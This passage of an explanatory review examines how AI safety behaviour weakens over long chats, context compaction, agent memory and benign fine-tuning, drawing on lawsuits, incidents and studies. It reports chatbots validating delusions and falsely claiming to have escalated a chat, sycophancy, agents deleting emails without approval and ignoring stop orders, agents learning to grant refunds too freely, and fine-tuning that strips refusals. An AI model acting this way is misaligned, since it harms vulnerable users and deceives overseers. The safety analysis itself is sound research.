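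Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published an analysis, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die, and it urged him to alert the US National Security Agency. Adler is a critic of the industry. Fortune (2025) reports that he publicly warned when he left OpenAI that AI labs were racing ahead without robust safety solutions. But his main findings rest on quoted messages, and OpenAI confirmed one of the most damaging findings.

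That finding concerns what happened after Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him. He asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it told him several times that it had flagged the chat for human review. ChatGPT cannot do this, as OpenAI told Adler. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and its stored memories. The false assurances are poor evidence that learned behaviour had faded, because although they came at the end of a very long exchange, chatbots also make false claims about their abilities in short ones.

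Adler also ran some of the messages through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab. In a sample of 200, more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. This rate could reflect a decline from balanced answers to more agreeable ones, or ChatGPT might have agreed with nearly everything from the first day. Telling which would require scoring the messages in order.

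Nolan recounts that Brooks finally broke out of the delusion with the help of Google's Gemini. This resembles a fresh-conversation test, since Gemini was not part of the earlier exchange. But Gemini also had different weights, so we can't tell whether the new context or the new model made the difference. A new ChatGPT conversation with memory off would have been a cleaner comparison.

### The Raine case

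Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after seven months of using ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on the day the company published its statement about long conversations. Their later filing, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods of suicide, validated his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. These are allegations rather than findings.

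OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that Adam had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The number of referrals does not show whether ChatGPT's answers were safe, because a model can recommend a hotline and give an unsafe answer in the same reply, as Adam's parents allege ChatGPT sometimes did.

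The parents accept that long conversations weaken safeguards, but call this a "distraction" from what they regard as the real cause, a deliberate change in OpenAI's rules. In guidelines from 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse certain self-harm content. In May 2024 it introduced its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, with instructions to give distressed users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". A revision in February 2025 moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care, but still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling it.

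The parents also allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. If so, a long context cannot be the whole explanation, because in those cases there was no earlier safe behaviour to lose. The rule change does not fully explain the alleged replies either, because a rule to keep listening to someone does not require helping them hurt themselves. The complaint also does not show how OpenAI used either version of the rule in training.

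Some of the parents' own evidence suggests that long conversations weaken safety constraints. They cite GPT-5's system card, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions when the tester asked one question at a time and 73.5 per cent in dialogues of several turns. They treat the second test as a more realistic version of the first. But unless both tests used the same requests, harder requests in the second could explain some or all of the drop.

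The alleged failures were also spread over thousands of chats. One growing context can't cause failures in many separate conversations unless something carries over between them. The remaining possible causes are ChatGPT's saved memory, Adam's own messages, and the way the model behaved from the start.

### Other explanations for the failures

GPT-4o may simply have flattered people too much. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model. According to the LessWrong post *On “ChatGPT Psychosis” and LLM Sycophancy*, the updated model praised people with obvious delusions for stopping their medication. Edelson PC quotes OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Retraining had changed the model's weights, so the flattery could appear in the first reply of a new chat, and withdrawing the update removed it.

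That update is a clear example of safety behaviour changing between versions, but it was not in use during either case. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, and Brooks's episode took place in May, after its withdrawal. A milder tendency to flatter could still have contributed to both. In Nicholls and colleagues' test, some of GPT-4o's replies were risky before it was given any of the dialogue.

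A tendency like this can get worse without any change in the model. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's habits and a person's biases reinforce each other. The user states a belief, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. They simulated this process to show that it can happen, but the simulation doesn't measure how often it does. The loop also suggests another way to read a figure from Adam's parents, who allege that OpenAI's system flagged two or three of his messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. The rise could reflect his worsening state and heavier use as well as the model's behaviour.

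Saved memory could have carried information between the separate chats. OpenAI turned the feature on by default, and the parents allege that ChatGPT used it to build a detailed profile of Adam and keep him engaged. They also say that the stored notes recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". Such notes could make a model's replies more intimate, as the parents argue, but they should also have made ChatGPT more careful. Their effect depends on how the model was trained to use them.

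Classifiers can fail even when the model's training is intact. In its August post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the severity. The complaint describes a possible example, in which the last photograph Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk. But the parents also say that the system flagged 377 messages, 23 with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation. If that is right, the classifiers often detected the danger but the product did not act on it.

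A developer can also change the model during a user's months of conversation. When Anthropic released the Claude models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that they handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that updated instructions in its app largely fixed the problem. A user who changed models that week might have blamed their long chat for the difference. By contrast, Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in conversations of several turns.

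Finally, Brooks and Raine are known because their conversations ended badly. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users that Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* mentions, that comes to

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week

A few transcripts cannot show how ChatGPT usually treats these people, and neither can more lawsuits, because people sue only when something has gone wrong. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), an order on coordinating such suits, lists Raine and several others, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October.

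Heavy users would also see more failures even if long use had no effect on the model. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is unsafe. Someone who sends ten messages a week will get an unsafe reply about once every two years, while someone who sends 300 a day, as Adam allegedly did near the end, will get about two a week. Cases that reach the courts will therefore tend to involve very long use, whether or not it affects the model.

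Company figures probably have the opposite bias. Santa Clara University quotes Adler warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI often reports improvements without giving the starting rates, which does little to address this concern.

### How Anthropic tests long conversations

Anthropic publishes more of the underlying rates. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, its experts wrote a persona, aims and tactics for each simulated user, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the part. A conversation counted as a success only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. These are the September results for suicide and self-harm:

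| Model | Single risky message, no system prompt | Whole conversation, no system prompt | Whole conversation, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% | Not available in the app |

The margins of error are wide, at 9 to 14 points for whole conversations without a system prompt. Even so, the fall from the first column to the second is far too large to be chance. Some of it is built into the scoring, because one bad reply fails a conversation. But at Fable 5.1's rate for single messages, a conversation would need about 73 replies before the chance of a clean record dropped to 60 per cent:

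0.993⁷³ ≈ 0.60

Unless the test conversations were that long, something else lowered the scores.

The longer conversations may have been judged by a stricter standard. The single-message test measured whether a reply was harmless, but in the longer conversations Anthropic's experts also objected when the model partly validated self-harm as a way of coping, even in replies that discouraged it. The simulated users also used tactics, so the pressure on the model was not entirely benign. A score for a whole conversation also does not show whether the failure came in the second reply or the twentieth.

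Anthropic's reviewers found that, within conversations, the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn" across the risk areas they tested. This is close to what OpenAI had described a year earlier. The reviewers said the problem was not pervasive and that the app's system prompt partly prevented it.

Adding the system prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate of appropriate responses from 60 to 94 per cent with the same weights, so the model could respond appropriately in most of the conversations it had failed. Anthropic says its system prompts apply in the Claude apps but not to software that other companies build on the API. Those companies have to write their own safety instructions, and a vulnerable person using one of their products may get appropriate responses closer to 60 per cent of the time.

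Anthropic's tests also cover conversations like that of our hypothetical user with an eating disorder. When a simulated user described restricting their food, Mythos 5.1 still tended to estimate calories, mostly to persuade them to eat more. The app's system prompt, which tells Claude to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating, made this less common.

### Conversations that are already going badly

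A model that behaves well from the start of a conversation may not recover when the earlier replies were poor. To test this, Anthropic had newer models pick up partway through real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, sometimes handling the user poorly, and the new model reads those replies as its own.

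When continuing conversations that had already gone poorly, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent and Opus 4.1 36 per cent. Anthropic ran these tests without a system prompt, so the differences came from the models. A poor history evidently does not force a model to continue in the same way, and newer training had made it much easier for models to correct their behaviour.

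The results were much worse for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back, which testers sometimes found excessive. Opus 4.5 did worst in this test although it had done best of the three in the suicide and self-harm test, so a model that can recover in a crisis may still go along with a delusion like Brooks's.

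Outside testing of Claude is more limited, but Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the app with memory on and off, using accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and it held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

Anthropic has also used long-conversation reminders. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post by Claude users, says the app adds these hidden instructions to the end of a user's message once a chat passes a certain length or a classifier flags something. The post is weak evidence for the details, but the method is consistent with the experiments in which a short reminder restored a model's earlier behaviour. It puts the instruction next to the latest request instead of thousands of words before it. Users cannot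 see the added text, so they may notice only that a friendly chatbot has suddenly become cautious, and suspect that the company has changed the model.

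## What agents lose when their history is summarised

AI agents often need compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, because hours of work fill the context with files, web pages and tool output. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything", the agent no longer has it, whereas attention dilution only weakens an instruction that is still in the context.

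### How a summary loses a prohibition

Compaction starts when

length of history ≥ α × L

where L is the largest number of tokens the model can take in and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. With L = 128,000 and α = 0.8, it starts at about 102,000 tokens. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had models summarise histories of about 100,000 tokens, the average summary was between 350 and 860 tokens long, depending on the model and the material. More than 99 per cent of the text was gone.

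Suppose a user tells an agent to find duplicate files on a shared drive and not to delete anything until the user has seen the list. The agent opens thousands of files, the context fills up, and a model writes this summary:

> Goal: clean up duplicates on the shared drive. Progress: 3,000 of 5,000 files checked, 412 duplicates found. Next: check the remaining files and clear the duplicates.

A user asks an agent to find duplicate files but not to delete any. The summary of the agent's history records its progress but omits the prohibition, and describes the task as clearing duplicates rather than finding them. When the user then types "carry on", the agent takes this as permission and deletes 412 files. The prohibition was easy to omit because the agent had obeyed it by not deleting anything, which left no trace in the work.

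### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described a real case much like this. Yue had been testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a practice inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in the real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction".

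This explanation is plausible, but it depends on Yue's account. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says TechCrunch could not verify what happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* uses the word "reportedly". The posts do not include the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. Other causes are also possible. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions that were easy to find in the agent's files, but told another user that some might have remained. TechCrunch suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the practice inbox.

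Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going. Yue's screenshot shows three orders to stop between 6.01 and 6.03 pm, but the agent kept executing commands until Yue ran to the computer. Those orders came after the summary, so it could not have dropped them. They may not have reached the model while it was busy, or it may have read them and carried on.

People exaggerated the story as they retold it. Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at Mobile World Congress, a large technology fair, who said that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox".

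### Recreating the case

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had a simulated inbox of 460 emails with tools to list, read and delete them. The user's first message asked for suggestions and included "don't act until I tell you to". After that, a script sent only prompts to continue. The software compacted the history once, when it passed 100,000 tokens.

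The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13. The summary and the inbox were the same in both conditions, so the missing instruction must have caused many of the deletions. The remaining 13 suggest that the summary also contributed to deletions in some other way, perhaps by presenting deletion as the task. In one of these 13 sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

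The sample is smaller than it looks. The team ran the agent up to compaction 20 times and then continued each run with five different phrases, such as "Keep going" and "Go on". The 100 sessions therefore contain only 20 different summaries, and "none before compaction" means none in 20 runs. If the true rate were 10 per cent, 20 clean runs would still happen about one time in eight:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

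### What an agent does without the rule

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced the loss of information themselves instead of using a summariser. Their simulated agents had legitimate jobs, such as recovering a failing service, and a permitted way to finish them. At some point, a forbidden shortcut also became available. In one job, the agent could prepare to restore an earlier version of software but needed the release owner's approval before restoring it.

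In four such settings, with five models and 100 runs per condition, agents never broke a rule when they had either the full history or a summary that kept the rules. When the researchers deliberately left the rules out of the summary, agents took the forbidden action in 87 per cent of runs.

The researchers chose those four settings from an earlier experiment because violations had been common in them. Across all ten settings in that experiment, the violation rate was 62 per cent without the rules and zero when they were restored. In a separate set of six settings, the rate was 55 per cent without the rules and 9 per cent with them, so even an agent that can read a rule sometimes breaks it. Urgency mattered much less, with a deadline or similar pressure raising the rate in those six settings from 49 to 61 per cent when the rules were missing.

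Calling this a "violation" is slightly unfair, because a reasonable person who had to recover a service, had a tool for it and had no instruction to wait might do what the agent did.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) let models write the summaries. Seven models read a company rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, did some unrelated work, and then received a request that would break the rule. No model carried out the request while the rule was still in its context. After the history was summarised, models carried out 30 per cent of the requests. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

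GLM-5.1 appeared to be the most obedient model in this comparison because of the summaries it was given. It broke the rules 7 per cent of the time with its own summaries and 53 per cent of the time when Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gap is large. Only the summaries changed between the two conditions, while the weights and requests stayed the same.

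When Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Few developers would compress hours of work into 15 words, but repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 per cent after four rounds.

### How often real summaries drop rules

Researchers who deliberately remove a safety constraint from every summary can test how its loss affects an agent's behaviour, but not how often summaries omit constraints in practice. Measuring that frequency requires summaries that models wrote during realistic work.

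In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used stronger models on long tasks. One task was to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, wrapping it in new code or using the internet. These three rules against cheating appeared once, in the first message. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints.

They found that realistic compaction does remove constraints. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth was missing about two. A rule that one summary leaves out cannot return in the next unless somebody restates it. Losses varied widely by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropping 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51.

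The team also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81 per cent of them. They lost only 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. A second judge model put the overall loss at 24.5 per cent instead of 19.

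Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept far fewer constraints, only 17 per cent on average. Their test material explains some of the gap. They made long chat histories by joining about 128 separate conversations and putting the constraint in the first, and a summariser could reasonably treat such an old instruction as finished. They also used mainly smaller open-weight models. But the artificial histories do not explain the whole gap, because no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of the constraints that people had written in real software bug reports.

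Whether a constraint survives summarisation depends on its position in the history and the history's length. On histories of agent work, one of the better summarisers tested retained 36 per cent of constraints placed in the first user message, 57 per cent of those in the middle and 80 per cent of those in the last. Retention on the same kind of material reached about 90 per cent when histories were 10,000 tokens long instead of 100,000. Most people give instructions at the start of a long job, where a summary is most likely to drop them.

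Dropping a rule and breaking it are different events, and the studies disagree most about how closely they are linked:

| Study | How the rule was lost | Broken when dropped | Broken when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, four settings | Researchers left it out | 87% | 0% |
| Chen, 81 episodes | Very short summary | 40% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | Ordinary summary | 37% | 8% |
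| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Ordinary summary | 29% | 19% |
| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding programs | Ordinary summary | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The last two differences could easily be chance. In the program-rebuilding task, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction, when the rule was still in the context. For the two GPT models, most violations came after a summary had dropped the rule, but their summaries dropped rules so often that this timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations.

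The studies fit together better if we split the risk into parts:

risk = d × o × v

Here d is the chance that a summary drops a rule, o is the chance that an occasion to break it comes up later, and v is the chance that the agent then breaks it. Ying and colleagues fixed d and o at 1, so their 87 per cent measures v alone, in settings where the forbidden action was tempting. In the real coding sessions, d was 0.19, o was about 0.5 and v was 0.29:

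0.19 × 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 0.03

About 3 per cent of the constraints were dropped and then broken. Some would have been broken anyway, since agents also broke 19 per cent of the constraints that summaries kept. Subtracting that rate from v leaves about 1 per cent of constraints whose violation could be attributed to compaction, if the difference is real. That rate is low for coding preferences but worrying for an agent that can delete everything in an inbox, especially as a long job may involve a dozen compactions.

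### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues call benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because what agents lose in summarisation hardly affects their scores. For the two models with million-token contexts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task performance was nearly the same whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. An agent that forgets its progress can check the files it has written, but it can't recover a forgotten prohibition that way because the prohibition appeared only in the conversation.

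Compaction can still damage an agent's work when little of that work is saved in files. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, compacted the history partway through, and let the agent finish. It succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time on average. Later compaction led to worse results on web research, where the evidence existed only in the context, but better results on coding. The average probably overstates the loss, because the agent was allowed only as many steps as the original successful run had used, and some runs might have exceeded that limit even with their full history.

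### Why this is not trained behaviour fading

A summary that omits a stated constraint doesn't change the model's weights, so putting the constraint back usually makes the model follow it again at once. Chen tested this with GLM-5.1, which broke the rules 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted them and never when they were added back to the same summary.

Chen's tasks also allow a comparison with trained constraints. Five of the rules were arbitrary company policies, which a model would have no reason to follow unless told to. The other four covered things that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number or switching off security logs. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company policies and by 6 for the others. Violations of the rules on social security numbers and security logs did not increase. Those refusals were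 probably trained into the weights, which summarising the history doesn't change.

A trained constraint can still fail if the summary omits the facts that would trigger it, such as our hypothetical user's remark about an eating disorder. ChatGPT's safety summaries are meant to preserve such warning signs.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Constraints can be protected from the summariser by storing them where it cannot edit them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the software then attached to every summary. This kept 90 to 95 per cent of constraints and raised compliance from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. The compliance questions had two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

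Chen's version, which reinserts the exact wording of a rule after each compaction, brought violations to zero in all seven models using about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, so it did not make them overcautious. Putting a rule in the system prompt worked equally well where the software does not compact that prompt. So did a method of shortening the history that always keeps the oldest messages. These methods are all easier to apply to a rule that has been stated explicitly than to one the agent has to infer.

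Users can help a little by marking an instruction as important or repeating it. Both made Wang and colleagues' summarisers more likely to keep the instruction, though the benefit of repetition levelled off at about 30 mentions. Saving the whole history to a file is less promising, because an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

A model may break a rule even when the summary preserves it. Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails in 13 sessions after the user had just repeated the instruction. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deletion, it is safer for the software to block the command until the user approves it, because the block works regardless of what the summary says or how the model responds to it. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, agents with no forbidden action available caused no violations even without the rules. That is true almost by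 definition, but it is also the reason to limit an agent's permissions.

### Memory that agents carry between tasks

Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next to reuse what worked, and here the trouble comes from the notes themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write down useful strategies. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context.

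The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Nobody had attacked the agent or changed its weights. Unlike the compaction results, these results show a trained constraint weakening, and notes about fixing software were enough to cause it. The comparison does not separate the effect of what the notes said from the effect of adding more text about getting code to work.

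Telling the agent that the notes were only for reference brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9 per cent, still well below its original rate with the same weights and no notes.

Another test used a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings customers gave. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began offering refunds too freely. The researchers checked it with only ten questions at a time, so the timing of the change is uncertain, but the logs support their account of it. They also wrote 40 sets of memories by hand in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often followed the shortcut against the user's interests. When the researchers removed the memories, they saw no unsafe responses from any of the models. Like the test with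 forced omissions, this one shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how often agents form such memories themselves.

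## What further training on harmless data does

A company can build a customer chatbot by fine-tuning an existing model on its own examples, such as past support conversations. Nobody intends to weaken the model's refusals, so this is benign pressure, but unlike a long conversation, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A constraint lost this way is therefore absent from the start of every new conversation.

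Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought the problem to wide attention with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on three kinds of data, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' policies forbid. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

Training on ten harmful requests with harmful answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent, at a cost of less than $0.20. Another ten examples contained nothing harmful, but taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its answers by agreeing. Training on them raised the rate from 0 to 87.3 per cent.

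The third kind was ordinary. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and one pass through either was enough to weaken both models:

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

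Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Extra passes through the data did not always add to the loss, perhaps because overtrained models also became worse at answering harmful requests. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered those subjects less well, or that pretraining had left the models more inclined to help with them.

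### How newer models fare

The largest recent test is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

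The type of harmless data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca with LoRA weakened refusals in all 21 versions made from the seven main models, and compliance rose by a median of 22 points. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the maths problems. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could also change the result by up to 26 points.

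Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found less damage in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a cleaned version of Alpaca, and its average harm score on one test rose from about 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the same model complied with 34 to 59 per cent of harmful requests after training on general instruction data. The two teams used different versions of the data, different settings and different scoring, and it is unclear which of these explains the gap. A company can't assume either result will apply to its own model, particularly if it is a large commercial model, since neither team tested one.

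Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found in *SPQR* that ordinary fine-tuning can also make image generators produce content that safety training had blocked.

### Safety training and the first words of a reply

There are several competing explanations for why further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety constraints, and more than one may be right. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists one of the best known: safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Models tend to continue as they began, so a model that opens with "I can't" will usually refuse. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers teaches a model to begin helpfully, which may be enough to weaken its refusals even if little else changes.

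Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the competition between the two openings. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score. The margin is

m = (highest score of a refusal word) − (highest score of a compliance word)

If the model had only those two words to choose from, the probability of starting with a refusal would be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

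A margin of 3 gives a 95 per cent chance of refusing, and a margin of −1 gives 27 per cent. A fairly small change in scores at one position can therefore turn a model that nearly always refuses into one that usually complies. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on just 100 Alpaca examples and found that the scores for refusal words still rose through the model's layers, but the scores for compliance words now rose more.

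They also tried starting the model's replies with "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. One version of the model had received 256 extra safety examples before the Alpaca training, and another had received about 10,000. The prefix cut unsafe answers from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the first version and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the second. Some drop was to be expected, because almost any model is likely to decline after apologising. But both versions had the same Alpaca training, so the proportionally much larger drop in the second suggests that some effect of its extra safety training remained.

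*LookAhead Tuning* (2025) supports the same explanation. It reports that the more fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of a model's first few tokens, the further the model's safety falls. The explanation would also account for the difference between datasets, since a model trained on Alpaca learns how to begin answering requests of every sort, while one trained on maths problems learns how to begin a calculation.

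### Harmless examples that push in a harmful direction

A second explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of a training example shows how the model's error on that example changes as each weight changes, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g be the gradient for a harmless example, h the gradient for a harmful answer, and η the learning rate. One small training step on the harmless example changes the model's error on the harmful answer by about

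−η (g · h)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, g · h is positive and the error on the harmful answer falls, so that answer becomes more likely even though it was never in the training data.

Guo and colleagues tested whether resemblance to harmful data is the main cause by picking the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 52.7 per cent of harmful requests after training on them, compared with 76.2 per cent after training on 100 random examples. Resemblance evidently makes the damage worse, but even the least similar examples left the model giving unsafe answers more than half the time. When the examples were ranked another way, one version of the model did worse after training on the supposedly safer set (70.6 against 63.4 per cent).

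### General overwriting

The simplest possibility is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses its refusals along with much else. Training clearly did some general damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples, although they describe the loss of other abilities as mild. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the model had lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0 per cent, close to guessing. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times the one that Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2, so these figures probably overstate the damage that careful fine-tuning would do.

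If overwriting explained the lost refusals, we might expect the model to become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues checked this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. They trained each probe on the original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. To measure how well a probe separated the two kinds of request, they used

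d′ = (mean score for harmful − mean score for harmless) / (spread of the scores)

At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, where the model is about to choose its first word, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in the models that still refused. Harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side there, and those that a model went on to answer had shifted furthest.

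So the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the change appeared when they began to respond. The result is less clear on requests from other collections, where the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84 per cent of the separation at the end of the request. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin, which they take as evidence that the final layer causes the failure. But the model does hardly any computation between the final layer and the choice of a token, so copying that layer's activations would reproduce most of the safe model's output wherever the damage had occurred.

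### Unlearning refusal on harmless requests

The newest account, in *Safety Offset Learning*, concerns harmless requests that look dangerous. A safety-trained model may refuse them at first. If the training data pairs them with helpful answers, the model learns to help where it used to refuse, and it may then also help with requests that really are harmful.

To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted alarming keywords into ordinary instructions and kept the original harmless answers. With four keywords at the end of each instruction, the model at first refused 94 per cent of the instructions, yet after training on them it complied with only 5 per cent of harmful requests. When the same keywords were scattered through each instruction, it at first refused 91 per cent, and after training it complied with 69 per cent of harmful requests. The researchers argue that a model can learn to ignore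 a few odd words at the end, but can't do this when the words could be anywhere, so it becomes less inclined to refuse in general. They trained only one model per condition, though a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

A second experiment kept the answers and the amount of training the same. The team rewrote 100 instructions in four ways, so that the model initially refused 6, 18, 49 or 88 per cent of them. After training, its average harm score was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. After training on the original instructions, the score was 1.00.

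This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but Wang and colleagues designed their data to produce it. The same model refused only 3 per cent of ordinary Alpaca instructions, which left little refusal to unlearn, so the mechanism does not easily explain why plain Alpaca did so much damage in Cao and colleagues' tests. It may matter more to a developer who is training a model to stop refusing innocent questions.

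### Training for reasoning

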